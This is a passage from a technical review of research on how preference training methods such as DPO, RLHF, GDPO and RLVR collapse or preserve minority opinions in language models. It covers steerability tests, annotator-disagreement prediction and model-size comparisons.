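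In *No Preference Left Behind*, Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024) observed this imbalance in two small models, GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) and Pythia-2.8B. During DPO training, the margins rose for comparisons where the chosen answer expressed the most common opinion, but they were negative and kept falling for the least common opinion. Some of this is unavoidable, because a model that ranks A above B must have a negative margin for anyone who chose B. The better test is how often the trained model expresses each opinion.

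For that test, Yao and colleagues used GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of survey questions with the distribution of answers in each country. GPT-3.5 rephrased the questions and wrote a response for each opinion. In the training pairs, the preferred opinions followed the country's distribution and the rejected ones were random. The table gives the average Jensen-Shannon distance between the model's opinions and the country's, where zero is a perfect match.

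| Country | GPT-2: SFT | GPT-2: DPO | GPT-2: GDPO | Pythia: SFT | Pythia: DPO | Pythia: GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.261 | 0.385 | 0.188 | 0.122 | 0.352 | 0.068 |
| Pakistan | 0.263 | 0.370 | 0.187 | 0.126 | 0.328 | 0.083 |
| South Africa | 0.295 | 0.482 | 0.185 | 0.137 | 0.386 | 0.087 |

In all six cases, DPO left the model further from the population than supervised fine-tuning (SFT) had. The formula for the optimum suggests that this happens because DPO adds the preferences implied by the pairs to a model that already has them. On one question, 56% of respondents said the European Union was doing a somewhat good job of responding to climate change, and 8% said it was doing a very bad job. Suppose SFT has taught the model these shares exactly and the rejected opinions are drawn evenly from the others. The pairs then imply a reward gap of log(56/8) between the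 two opinions. Even at λ = 1, DPO makes the final shares proportional to the squares of the original ones, which raises the majority opinion from 56% to about 81%. At λ = 0.1, its share exceeds 99.9%.

The remedy, group distributional preference optimization (GDPO), separates the choice of opinion from the writing of the answer. The model first produces a token for a belief b, such as "somewhat good job", and then a response that expresses it:

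$$p(y|x) = \sum_b p(b|x)\,p(y|x,b)$$

One part of GDPO's loss fits the belief probabilities to the survey. The other applies DPO to the responses, with the matching belief already given to the model. A supporter's choice and an opponent's choice then follow different beliefs, so they no longer cancel. GDPO raised the margins for both common and rare opinions and came closest to the survey distribution in every case. When Yao and colleagues trained with each part of the loss separately, nearly all of the improvement in the distribution came from fitting the belief probabilities.

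The responses were less reliable than the belief tokens. According to GPT-4o, only 58% of the GDPO-trained Pythia model's responses for the United States contained the opinion the model had just stated, up from 47% after either SFT or DPO. GDPO also requires each answer to be labeled with the belief it expresses, and most preference datasets lack these labels. Its main limitation is that it aims to mix opposing opinions rather than synthesize them.

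### Training towards one side of a value

The collapse of a model's usual answer to one side would matter less if users could still get the opposing view by asking for it. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested whether training also prevents this. They used CDEval, a set of 2,953 everyday dilemmas built on Geert Hofstede's six dimensions of cultural difference. Each dimension has two opposite poles, such as individualism and collectivism, and each question offers two actions, one for each pole. For example, one question asks whether to plan a trip in detail or leave it flexible.

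The researchers trained separate copies of each model towards each pole, which gave twelve runs for each combination of model and method. They used SFT on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4, DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF on Llama-3.1. They held out about half of the questions, including all those about work and family, for testing.

The tests had three parts. In the default test, the model chose between the two actions without being told which view to take. In the steerability test, the prompt described a pole and told the model to answer accordingly, and a question counted only if the model obeyed for both poles. In the recognition test, the prompt described a pole, asked which action matched it, and stated that the model's own preference was irrelevant. The model also had to be right for both poles in this test. The table shows the averages for Llama-3.1, including a repair described below.

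| Test on new questions | Before training | After SFT towards one pole | After the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default answer matches the trained pole | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Follows both poles when told to | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognises both poles' answers | 76% | 11% | 94% |

The default figure starts at 50% because the average includes a run towards each pole. The results were almost the same for work and family, so the model had learned to favour a value in general, not just the right answers to particular questions.

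A model can favor one pole by default and still be steerable to the other. With DPO, GPT-4.1 mini gave the trained pole's answer almost every time at every setting, but a stronger KL penalty (higher λ) preserved its ability to take the other side. It could follow both poles on more than 80% of questions when λ was 2, but on fewer than 25% when λ was 0.05.

The models also lost less than the multiple-choice results indicate. Dierking and colleagues had the Llama models answer in their own words, and a language model rated each answer from 1 to 7. When told to argue for the pole that training opposed, the models scored 6.28 before SFT and 5.12 after it. The second score is still above the midpoint of 4, so on average the models still argued for the requested side after SFT, although they almost never chose that side's action when given two options.

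In the RLHF runs, free-form steerability fell during training, but a weaker KL penalty did not make it fall further. Models trained with λ = 0.1 ended at 4.31, while those trained with the weaker penalty, λ = 0.001, ended at 5.38. A weaker penalty is clearly linked to lost steerability in the multiple-choice results, but not in the free-form results.

### When a quarter of the labels disagree

Dierking and colleagues also ran RLHF with disagreement in the data. They trained reward models on one comparison per question, reversing the preferred answer on a random 25% or 45% of the questions. They then trained Llama-3.1 against these reward models at several values of λ.

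| Labels for and against the trained pole | Default matches trained pole, λ = 0.2 | Default matches trained pole, λ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 100/0 | 52% | 92% |
| 75/25 | 58% | 93% |
| 55/45 | 47% | 70% |

With a weak penalty, labels split 75/25 had the same effect as unanimous labels. This is largely because the reward models trained on the split labels gave the majority pole's answer the higher reward on nearly all questions, including most of those where the label favored the other answer.

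The 93% does not establish that training amplified a 75% majority. The test counts a question as matching whenever the trained pole's answer is the more probable one, so a model that gave that answer exactly 75% of the time on every question would reproduce the annotators' split and still score 100%. The formula does predict near-total collapse here, because it divides typical reward gaps of 0.03 to 0.26 by 0.001, but the default scores alone cannot distinguish collapse from a fair mixture.

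The 70% in the last row is also misleading as a sign of moderation. The 55/45 reward models had learned very little, with typical gaps of 0.01 or less, and they often scored the wrong side higher. In the published figures, the twelve reward models on average gave the trained pole a higher reward on about two-thirds of the new questions. That is close to 70%, so the trained model may have given whichever answer the reward model scored higher on each question, however small the gap.

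The reversed labels were also on different questions from the unreversed ones, so no question had labels favoring both sides. The experiment shows that a majority preference can spread from one question to another, but it did not test what happens when labels for the same question are split 60/40.

At the other end of the range, λ = 0.1 kept the models in four of the six dimensions on the answer the untrained model already preferred, whichever pole they were trained towards. This matches the earlier calculation for a reference model that rarely recommends closure. But many of these models were damaged. On average, models at this setting gave the two answer letters only 13% of the next-token probability, so comparing the letters covers only a small part of their behaviour. Each setting also had only one run, so small differences between the figures may be due to chance.

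### Recognising the other side's answer

A model that fails to take the requested side may not recognise which answer belongs to that side, or it may recognise the answer and still not give it. In the SFT runs, Dierking and colleagues found that most failures to follow an instruction occurred on questions where the model also failed the recognition test.

They then took the Llama models that had collapsed under SFT and trained them only to match answers to descriptions of the poles. A small number of updates brought recognition back to 94% and steerability to 95% (last column of the first table), while their default answer stayed on the trained pole for 90% of questions. The models also followed instructions in free-form answers at least as well as before any one-sided training. So a developer may be able to restore access to the minority's view without changing the model's usual answer.

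Two details weaken this result. Although the average doesn't show it, the default fell to 35% in one run, so the repair sometimes undid the original training. The recognition and steering prompts are also worded similarly, and Dierking and colleagues acknowledge that training on one may have directly improved performance on the other.

A second dataset, of Pew Research Center survey questions on which two groups, such as very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans, held opposite majority views, further complicates the link between recognition and steerability. On the political questions, one-sided SFT reduced steerability from 46% to 31% but raised recognition from 13% to 33%. If failed recognition were the main cause of lost steerability, the two should have moved together. Training on recognition still raised both to about 65%.

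The models may still have the knowledge despite their low recognition scores. Random guessing would be right for both poles about a quarter of the time, but the collapsed Llama models were right for both only 11% of the time on CDEval. They must have systematically favored one answer, probably the trained pole's, whatever the prompt described. This would also explain why the repair took so little training and why the models could still argue for the other side in prose.

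Either problem would make synthesis harder. To write a compromise on the high street, a model has to judge its drafts from the opponents' point of view and recognise that admitting disabled permit holders answers their objection, while planting more trees does not. A model that matches every description to its favoured answer would fail at this step, and a chain of thought that relied on the same judgement could approve a compromise that only the majority likes. This is an inference from the recognition results, since Dierking and colleagues did not ask any model to write a compromise. If it is correct, the repair might help with synthesis as well as steerability.

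### Setting the proportions in advance

Dierking and colleagues also propose a way to stop the default from collapsing. The developer chooses a target share q for each perspective, and training adds a penalty, with weight w, for departing from those shares. They prove that the new optimum lies between the target and the ordinary RLHF result:

$$p^*(s) \propto p_{\mathrm{RLHF}}(s)^{\lambda/(\lambda+w)}\; q(s)^{w/(\lambda+w)}$$

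Here s is a perspective, and within each perspective the answers keep the relative probabilities that RLHF would have given them. In the high street example, with an even reference model and λ = 0.1, ordinary RLHF gives closure a 98% share. With a 60/40 target, the share is 90% if w is 0.1 and 68% if w is 1. If w stays at 1 and λ approaches zero, the share tends to 69% instead of 100%.

Their practical version, stance-distribution matching, has a language model place sampled answers on the seven-point scale. It then pools the answers to all relevant questions and compares their distribution with the target. This takes far fewer samples than estimating the shares for each question separately. But a model could collapse completely on each question and still match the target. For example, it could recommend closing every high street and keeping every residential road open, provided that the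 totals are right.

The researchers tested the method on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in two runs. Each run rewarded one pole of one dimension and set a balanced target for another. In the first run, the default probability of the rewarded pole rose from 43% to 97%, and divergence from the target on the other dimension fell from 0.58 to 0.24. In the second, the probability rose from 82% to 91% and the divergence fell from 1.12 to 0.67. Much of that fall in divergence came from a drop in the share of neutral answers from 24% to 14%.

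This drop in neutral answers is a setback for synthesis. The judge was told to place answers that give both poles real weight at the midpoint of the scale, but both targets gave the midpoint a weight of zero. With the smoothing used in training, a midpoint answer in the second run initially received a penalty of about 5.5 points, while the reward model's typical gap between the two poles was only 0.45. A compromise over the high street would probably have been among the most heavily penalised answers.

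A developer could give the midpoint more weight, but answers that engage with neither pole also receive the midpoint score. The model could then meet the training target as easily with vague answers as with compromises.

### Telling the model which side to take

A simpler way to keep both preferences is to state in each prompt which one the user wants. *Meet Dynamic Individual Preferences* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) does this with preference-paired fine-tuning (PFT). Each training scenario appears twice, once with a description of one preference and its matching answer, and once with the opposite preference and answer. The model learns from both in the same update, and the two answers do not conflict because they belong to different prompts.

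GPT-4o wrote the scenarios, which cover risk-taking versus caution, competition versus collaboration, immediate versus delayed rewards, and intuition versus analysis. For each side of each pair, the table gives the share of multiple-choice questions on which the model followed the stated preference.

| Training | Qwen2.5-3B, first side | Qwen2.5-3B, second side | Llama-3.1-8B, first side | Llama-3.1-8B, second side |
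|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 64% | 48% | 55% |
| SFT on first side only | 85% | 35% | 94% | 64% |
| SFT on second side only | 34% | 86% | 67% | 88% |
| SFT on both sides | 85% | 74% | 90% | 83% |
| PFT on both sides | 88% | 82% | 92% | 86% |

One-sided training made the smaller model much worse at following the opposite preference, as in the CDEval experiments. The Llama model, however, got better at following the preference left out of training. The two studies differ in data, amount of training and prompts, so it is hard to say why only one of the two Llama models lost its steerability.

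Most of the benefit of PFT seems to come from having both sides in the data, since ordinary SFT on the same pairs does nearly as well in these two models. On a second dataset, both methods reached the study's best accuracy, 96.67%. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B, which averaged 75% with PFT but 60% with SFT on both sides, below its 66% without training. The second dataset is a poor test of contradictory preferences because it includes pairs where one side is wrong, such as making things up and being accurate.

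PFT makes a model's answers steerable, but the results do not show what the model would recommend if the user stated no preference. They are also not a clean test of models that answer directly, because Wang and colleagues report training on chains of thought written by other models. They also report that the choice of model made little difference.

### When a model acquires its stance

Experiments that begin with preference training can miss a lean the model already had. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak et al., 2025) tracked the stances of Llama-3 and Qwen3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters throughout post-training. At regular intervals, each model wrote five free-form answers to each of 550 questions on 11 contested topics, such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o classified the answers as supportive, neutral or opposed.

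The largest changes came early in supervised fine-tuning, and their direction depended on the data. Training the 3-billion-parameter Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, raised its share of neutral answers on immigration by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training. The same model trained on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions, became 15 points more supportive and hardly more neutral. Neither dataset was designed to teach a position on immigration.

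Preference training on standard data then changed much less. Bhatia and colleagues describe the effect as minimal, which fits most of their figures, but one method raised support on climate change by 27 points. They attribute the generally small changes to the data, in which the preferred and rejected answers usually express similar values and differ in style.

To test this explanation, they had a larger model write a supporting and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. They then trained on these pairs, with the supporting answer always preferred in some runs and the opposing one in others. The results on immigration for the Llama model depended heavily on the algorithm when the supporting answer was preferred:

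- With PPO, the reinforcement learning method often used in RLHF, support did not change.
- With SimPO, a relative of DPO that has no reference model, it rose by 15 points.
- With DPO, it rose by 53 points.

When the opposing answer was preferred, DPO moved the model only partway toward opposition, which did not become its main stance. Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's stability to its KL penalty, and a smaller penalty did allow larger shifts.

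SFT had set the reference model in the formula for the optimum, and preference training mostly built on that model. A one-sided answer may therefore come from SFT, and a developer who examines only the annotators' votes could miss the cause. Each run used votes for a single side, so the runs do not show how training on divided votes would change the model that SFT produced.

### No room for a third answer

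Among these experiments, only those of Yao and colleagues trained a single model on opposing choices for the same question without specifying whose view to take. The other experiments either never paired opposing choices with the same prompt, specified in the prompt which side to take, or used votes that all favored one side.

In most of these tests, models could not give an answer that combined the two preferences, and researchers could not have detected one. CDEval questions, for example, offer only a choice between two poles. Wang and colleagues also had annotators check a sample of their scenarios to confirm that nearly every option fitted only one of the two preferences. This makes the data cleaner for studying steerability, but it filters out the options that might satisfy both.

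Free-form answers can offer a compromise, but the scoring in these studies would not show it. In the study by Bhatia and colleagues, the answers GPT-4o classified as neutral could include refusals, lists of arguments, vague averages and workable compromises. The 38-point rise in neutral answers after training on WildChat might include some compromises, but Bhatia and colleagues suspect that it reflects the influence of GPT-3.5, the chatbot in many of those conversations, which tended to refuse or stay neutral.

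Model size also limits the evidence. In the studies that report it, the trained models range from 774 million to 8 billion parameters. Models of this size might fail to write a good compromise even when nothing in their training discourages it, so their failure would be weak evidence about a much larger model.

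## Tests of whether reasoning helps a model represent disagreement

To write a compromise over the high street, a model must represent that a large minority wants the road open, and why. Several studies test this precondition. In some, a model predicts how a set of annotators will split, and in others it answers as a particular person or group would. Doing well on both tasks would not show that a model can write a compromise, though failing would make that ability less likely.

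### Predicting how annotators split

In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) gave language models items that several people had labelled, together with the annotators' guidelines, and asked the models to estimate what share of the annotators had chosen each label. They used five datasets: one for detecting hate speech, three for recognising emotions and one for choosing the more helpful of two chatbot answers.

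The tests compared ordinary models trained with RLHF, answering either immediately or after a chain of thought, with reasoning models from the DeepSeek R1 family built on the same base models. They covered 60 setups, combining these three conditions with five model sizes, prompts with and without worked examples, and two ways of obtaining the prediction.

In one of those two ways, the model stated a percentage. In the other, it guessed the majority's label ten times and the researchers counted the guesses. The stated percentages were closer to the annotators' split than the counts were in 98% of comparisons on disputed items, so a model that names the majority's label every time may still be able to roughly estimate the minority's size. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) examines a similar gap in survey questions, where the opinions a model states for a group can differ from those its answer probabilities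 imply, even about the group's most common answer.

The results below use stated percentages. The error is the distance between the predicted and actual share, so a prediction of 75% for a 60/40 split has an error of 0.15. The table covers strongly disputed items, on which at least two annotators opposed the majority and the minority made up between a third and a half. It averages results over the five model sizes, with no worked examples in the prompts. The last column is for ModernBERT, a small text model that the researchers trained on 1,250 to 2,000 labelled items per task to predict the annotators' shares.

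| Dataset | RLHF, no reasoning | RLHF, chain of thought | R1 family | ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot answers | 0.272 | 0.202 | 0.240 | 0.094 |
| Hate speech | 0.233 | 0.207 | 0.222 | 0.246 |
| Positive emotion | 0.294 | 0.237 | 0.260 | 0.148 |
| Negative emotion | 0.279 | 0.217 | 0.261 | 0.153 |
| Ambiguous emotion | 0.223 | 0.193 | 0.246 | 0.138 |

In 50 matched comparisons on disputed items, some with worked examples and some without, a chain of thought reduced the ordinary models' error 70% of the time. The R1 models did better than RLHF models in only 18% of their comparisons. Ni and colleagues conclude that RLVR-style reasoning makes models worse at predicting disagreement.

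That conclusion is stronger than the data support. In the per-model results, the 18% corresponds to the nine cases in which an R1 model beat its RLHF counterpart whether or not the counterpart used a chain of thought. The R1 models won about half the time against counterparts that didn't use one. Their reasoning therefore helped less than an ordinary chain of thought, but it was not clearly worse than no reasoning.

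The true share on these items is always between a third and two thirds, so answering "50%" every time would give an error of at most 0.167. Every language model in the table has a higher average error than that.

The choice of items also favours models that give middling percentages for everything. On a random sample, where annotators agreed more often, the R1 models had the smaller error in 62% of comparisons. On the hate-speech items where R1 and DeepSeek-V3, its non-reasoning counterpart, differed most, V3's prediction implied more disagreement 87.5% of the time. Part of the R1 models' poor result may therefore come from a general tendency towards extreme percentages rather than from missing particular disputes. Giving middling percentages for everything does not improve the correlation between predicted and actual disagreement, and the two kinds of model did not differ significantly on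 that measure.

Ni and colleagues also made four of the R1 models reason for longer by replacing the marker that ends the chain of thought with the word "Wait", once or twice. On disputed items, this reduced the error in 60% and 57.5% of comparisons, which is not significantly better than chance. On random items, the figures were 65% and 72.5%, so longer reasoning may have helped a little there, but Ni and colleagues report that overall it rarely led to statistically significant improvements.

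### A reward that assumes one right answer

According to Ni and colleagues, the likely cause is that RLVR trains models on problems with a single correct answer. They compared the reasoning of R1 and V3 on 40 examples, with both models instructed to consider cultural and social differences. In 85% of cases, R1's chain of thought relied on the annotation guidelines, on the assumption that everyone would apply them in the same way, while V3's discussed people from different backgrounds. For example, one post accused "the left" of trying to steal an election with the help of technology companies. R1 did not count "the left" as a protected group, but V3 reasoned that people on the left might find the post offensive.

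Maximising average reward can lead a model to put most of its probability on a single output, as in preference training without a KL penalty. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) also notes this. Suppose a developer uses the high street question in RLVR and each time treats a randomly chosen annotator's vote as the correct answer. Recommending closure then earns an average reward of 0.6, and recommending that the street stay open earns 0.4, so the model maximises its reward by always recommending closure. The same is true if the majority's choice always counts as correct.

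Now suppose that the model states a share q for closure, and that it loses the squared distance between q and the annotator's vote v, which is 1 for closure and 0 otherwise. The average reward becomes

$$-\mathbb{E}\big[(q-v)^2\big] = -(q-0.6)^2 - 0.24$$

The best answer is now 60%, although the votes are the same as before.

*Reaching Beyond the Mode* also describes a calibration reward, under which the model states its confidence in an answer and loses reward if that confidence is wrong. If a randomly chosen vote is treated as the correct answer and the penalty is squared, the best policy is to recommend closure every time with 60% confidence. If the majority's choice is always treated as correct, the best confidence is 100%. Ni and colleagues likewise note that a model can be perfectly calibrated about the majority label and reveal nothing about the 40% who disagree.

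These calculations describe RLVR on contested questions. R1's verifiable problems were mainly in mathematics and programming, so applying the calculations to R1 also assumes that the effect carries over to hate speech. The R1 family is an imperfect test of this effect, because four of its five models are distillations, smaller models that learned to imitate R1's output. Only the full R1 went through large-scale RLVR. On disputed items without worked examples, its error was within about 0.01 of V3's with a chain of thought on every dataset. With worked examples, R1 did better on four of the five datasets. R1 and V3 are much larger than the models in the other pairs, and size could matter, but the results give little sign that RLVR itself did much damage.

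### What a chain of thought settles

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measured each reasoning model's answer probabilities before and after it wrote its chain of thought, which avoided comparing differently trained models. They tested seven open models on three sets of language questions, such as whether one sentence follows from another, with 100 annotators per question. Reasoning brought the probabilities closer to the annotators' distribution in 19 of the 21 combinations of model and question set. In several of those cases, it also made the model's top answer less accurate.

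They then gave each model chains of thought that the other models had written. The source of the chain accounted for about 99% of the variation in accuracy, which depends only on the top answer. It accounted for 9% to 22% of the variation in the distance between the model's distribution of answers and the annotators'. Most of the rest of that variation depended on which model read the chain.

On the high street prompt, this would mean that almost any model favours closure after a chain of thought that concludes in favour of closure, but the probability of keeping the street open depends mainly on the model. Chen and colleagues conclude that a chain of thought determines the top answer but does little to indicate how much support the alternatives should have.

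Their variance analysis, however, compares chains only with one another, so it can't measure a benefit that all chains share. Nearly every transplanted chain brought the probabilities closer to the annotators', which suggests that having some chain helped, even if it mattered little which one. The starting point may also have been unusually weak, because these models normally reason before they answer. The annotators' disagreements were about the meaning of sentences rather than their own preferences.

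### Rewarding the answer of one side

A developer can also reward a model's reasoning when it leads to the answer a particular side would give. In their study of steerable answering, Zhang and colleagues compared five ways of getting a model to give such answers, using two datasets. In Value Kaleidoscope, the model has to judge whether a given value supports an action, such as stealing food to feed orphans, opposes it, or does neither. In OpinionQA, it has to choose the most common answer in a given demographic group. The table shows accuracy in per cent for Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B.

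| Method | Values, Llama | Values, Qwen | Groups, Llama | Groups, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt for a chain of thought, no training | 62.4 | 65.5 | 53.5 | 55.7 |
| Fine-tune on answers alone | 77.1 | 78.8 | 67.7 | 69.4 |
| Fine-tune on synthetic chains | 76.9 | 76.1 | 65.8 | 66.1 |
| Fine-tune on human-written chains | 78.7 | 79.4 | – | – |
| RLVR with a chain of thought | 81.1 | 81.3 | 72.3 | 70.2 |

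Most of the improvement did not require reasoning. For Llama on the values dataset, fine-tuning on answers alone improved on prompting by 14.7 points, compared with 18.7 for RLVR. Training the models to imitate synthetic reasoning chains did slightly worse than training on answers alone in all four comparisons. RLVR did best in all four, beating fine-tuning on answers by 0.8 to 4.6 points.

Qwen's overall gain on the group questions was small, but with each answer category weighted equally, its accuracy rose from 60.5% to 74.4%. RLVR therefore probably helped most with the less common answers.

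The experiment can't show how much of RLVR's extra points came from the rewarded reasoning and how much from the learning algorithm, because none of the runs used reinforcement learning on direct answers. Zhang and colleagues think that GRPO's repeated attempts at each example act like additional data. With GRPO, the Llama model needed only 10% to 20% of the examples in the values dataset to match the other fine-tuning methods.

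The group questions also reproduce the majority problem on a smaller scale. If 55% of a group wants more government assistance, the reward treats the views of the other 45% as wrong. A model could learn to represent the majority view among liberals and among conservatives without representing the minority views within each group.

In *Reasoning Boosts Opinion Alignment in LLMs*, Berdoz, Billeter and colleagues (2026) trained a separate model for each of 18 Swiss parliamentary candidates, six German parties and 21 American survey respondents. Each model learned from some of the person's or party's recorded answers and then had to predict others. During GRPO, it wrote a short rationale and an answer. It received a reward for matching the recorded answer, and further rewards for following the required format and keeping to a target length.

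The table shows macro-F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and weight each answer category equally. Random guessing would score 50 on the Swiss questions, which allow only yes or no, and 33 on the others, which also allow a neutral answer.

| Base model and training | Switzerland | Germany | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuning | 63.4 | 49.0 | 42.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuning and GRPO | 66.9 | 52.5 | 40.7 |
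| Qwen3 8B, fine-tuning | 61.1 | 42.9 | 35.1 |
| Qwen3 8B, fine-tuning and GRPO | 65.1 | 49.4 | 38.4 |
| Magistral 24B, fine-tuning | 67.6 | 51.9 | 39.2 |
| Magistral 24B, fine-tuning and GRPO | 70.7 | 53.2 | 45.4 |

Adding GRPO to fine-tuning helped in eight of the nine cases. But the fine-tuning examples already included a rationale, so both rows for each model show results with reasoning. The gain came from rewarding the reasoning, as in the study by Zhang and colleagues, rather than from introducing it. GRPO without fine-tuning usually did worse than fine-tuning alone.

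A rationale may do little to constrain the answer. In one training example, the Llama model initially disagreed with the statement that unequal chances in life are not that big a problem, and appealed to equal opportunity. After training on a right-wing respondent, it agreed with the statement but still argued that everyone should have opportunities to improve their lives.

The trained models generally scored lower for right-wing profiles and often for centrist ones, and neutral answers were the hardest to predict. On the Swiss questions, models of right-wing candidates shifted to the left of those candidates, while models of left-wing and centrist candidates shifted to the right and became more conservative.

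Berdoz and colleagues reversed every Swiss candidate's answers and trained Llama again to test whether a political lean in the base model explained the unequal scores. Right-wing candidates, whose reversed answers resembled left-wing ones, became easier to predict. Their scores were still lower than the left-wing candidates' original scores, which suggests that the base model's lean was not the only cause. However, with 12 test questions per candidate, small differences between groups could be due to chance.

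A shift towards the centre is an error here, even if it might look like progress towards compromise. A model that underestimates how strongly shopkeepers object to closing the high street could propose a plan they would reject. The difficulty with neutral answers also matters, because a reader who is neutral about both A and B may be the easiest to win over with a third option.

### More thinking about the model's own answer

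Kour, Nakash and colleagues (2025), in *Think Again! The Effect of Test-Time Compute on Preferences, Opinions, and Beliefs*, tested what opinions models give when nobody has specified a perspective, which is a different task from predicting other people's views. They asked ten models questions on 20 subjective topics. They told the models to answer directly, to reason first, or to reason and then reconsider, and repeated each question five times.

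Reasoning made the answers slightly less consistent from run to run in nine of the ten models. For example, Llama 3.3 70B's consistency fell from 0.99 to 0.96, on a scale where 1 means that repeated answers were identical, and reconsidering lowered it to 0.93.

The strength of the models' opinions, measured as distance from a neutral answer on a scale from 0 to 1, rose in six models and fell in four. The five models with the weakest opinions became more opinionated, and the three with the strongest became less so. GPT-4o's score rose from 0.45 to 0.64, for instance, while Llama 3.3 70B's fell from 0.79 to 0.69. Refusals count as neutral, so some of the increases could come from models refusing less often after reasoning.

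Kour and colleagues obtained the reasoning by prompting, so their results are weak evidence of what reinforcement learning would do, but they suggest that a chain of thought does not consistently make answers more moderate. *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys* (2025) reports a similar lack of benefit when models answer as members of a demographic group. Prompting for a chain of thought gave about the same accuracy and diversity as asking directly, and the answers clustered heavily on particular options. Answers were more varied when the model was instructed to generate a range of different claims before answering.

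### Preferences that do not settle the answer

Even a model given everyone's stated preferences may not have enough information to choose a compromise. Suppose a resident ranks clean air first, disabled access second, shop trade third and parking fourth. This ranking does not show whether the resident would prefer a plan that delivers clean air and parking or one that delivers access and trade.

Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, gave questions of this kind to GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open model gpt-oss-120B. On almost every comparison, all four chose the set that contained the top-ranked item, usually without mentioning that this was an assumption. They did so even when the choice was between that item alone and 20 others.

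Offering "not enough information" as a multiple-choice option helped with some tasks, but on questions about incomplete rankings, Claude Sonnet 4.5 also chose it when the ranking did determine the answer. Letting the models write and run programs did not help with the comparisons of sets. The models wrote the same assumption into the code, and every answer was wrong.

A related problem arises when the preferences are complete but no valid solution exists. In one task, the models had to pair the members of two groups so that no two people who were not paired with each other would both like each other at least as much as their assigned partners. This is sometimes impossible when the rankings contain ties, and in those cases the models often proposed an invalid pairing. When the prompt allowed them to report that no solution existed, they recognised more of the impossible cases but also wrongly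 called more of the solvable ones impossible.

A model looking for a synthesis could fail in two ways. When asked whether hitting a pet is ever acceptable, it might force a compromise that neither camp accepts. In a dispute over closing the high street, it might list the arguments and declare the two sides irreconcilable, although a timed closure would satisfy both.

Hosseini and colleagues used formal puzzles with checkable answers, which should suit reasoning models better than political disputes do. They attribute the failures to training that assumes every question has an answer, but they trained no models to test this. All four models they tested date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

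### Separating the reward from the reasoning

Much of this evidence fits the view that what a model's reasoning is rewarded for matters more than whether the model reasons. Zhang and colleagues found that reasoning trained with rewards improved on direct answers, while reasoning trained by imitating synthetic chains did not. ModernBERT does not write out any reasoning, but after training on the share of annotators who chose each label, it predicted strong disagreement better than the average language model on four of five datasets. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) likewise argues that training on the full distribution of labels, rather than the majority label, produces models that track human disagreement.

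Other results fit this pattern less easily. Chen and colleagues found that nearly any chain of thought brought reasoning models closer to the annotators, though nobody had rewarded the chains for that. R1 and V3 also matched closely, which gives little support to the idea that rewarding single right answers damages a model's ability to represent disagreement. When Liu and colleagues trained models on the answers of opposing groups, reasoning reduced amplification.

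A decisive experiment would train copies of one model on the same set of divided annotator votes, and vary the reward and the reasoning separately. Half of the runs would reward the majority's answer, and the other half would reward stating a split close to the annotators'. Within each half, some models would reason before answering and others would answer immediately, all with the same reinforcement learning algorithm and number of attempts. *SHALA-LLM* (2026) already provides part of the method. It uses GRPO to reward stated distributions that match the annotators' and adjusts the rewards according to how much the annotators disagree.

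After training, every model would predict how answers to new questions split between the majority and the minority. If reasoning reduced the prediction error more than changing the reward did, the view that the reward matters more would be wrong. That view would also be doubtful if models rewarded only for the majority's answer learned to predict the minority's share as well as the models trained on the split did.

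The claim about RLVR needs a different test, one that measures how accurately a single model predicts disagreement before and after RLVR on mathematics alone, with a chain of thought both times. If its accuracy stayed the same, rewards for single right answers would not explain why the R1 models did worse than ordinary models with a chain of thought.

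## Comparisons across model sizes

A model's size is its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. Scale might help because extra parameters could let a model store more minority views and more practical knowledge, making it more likely to propose the timed closure.

Extra parameters also let a model fit its training target more closely, but whether this preserves the minority's share depends on the target. If supervised fine-tuning uses sample answers that split 60/40, the loss −0.6 log p − 0.4 log(1 − p) is lowest when the model recommends closure with probability p = 0.6, so a closer fit preserves that share. If developers keep only the majority's answers, the loss is lowest when the model recommends closure 100% of the time. In RLHF with λ = 0.1 and an evenly split reference model, the optimum is 98%. A small model that reaches only 80% would look fairer than a large one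 that reaches 98%, but only because it had fit its target less closely.

### Larger models that know the user's tastes

*PrefMoE* (Lyu, Zhang and van de Weijer, 2026) measured collapse at several sizes in models that answer questions about images. The models learned 50 people's tastes in entertainment, travel, lifestyle, shopping and fashion, then answered questions such as whether a particular person would like the activity in a picture. The paper uses the term "group preference collapse" for cases where the model attributes a popular taste, such as yoga, to someone who does not share it.

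Their measure uses yes/no questions about items that the person does not like:

$$\text{Collapse} = \frac{1}{|O|}\sum_{i \in O} \hat{y}_i \;\mathbb{1}\big[\mathrm{pop}(p_i) > \mathrm{pop}(p_i^*)\big]$$

O is the set of these questions, and ŷ is 1 if the model wrongly answers that the person likes item p. The popularity of an item is the number of people who like it, and p\* is an item in the same category that the person does like. A wrong "yes" counts only if p is more popular than p\*.

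| Model | Parameters | No training | Full fine-tuning | PrefMoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 7 billion | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 13 billion | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.14 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 72 billion | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 7 billion | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 32 billion | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.14 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 72 billion | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.11 |

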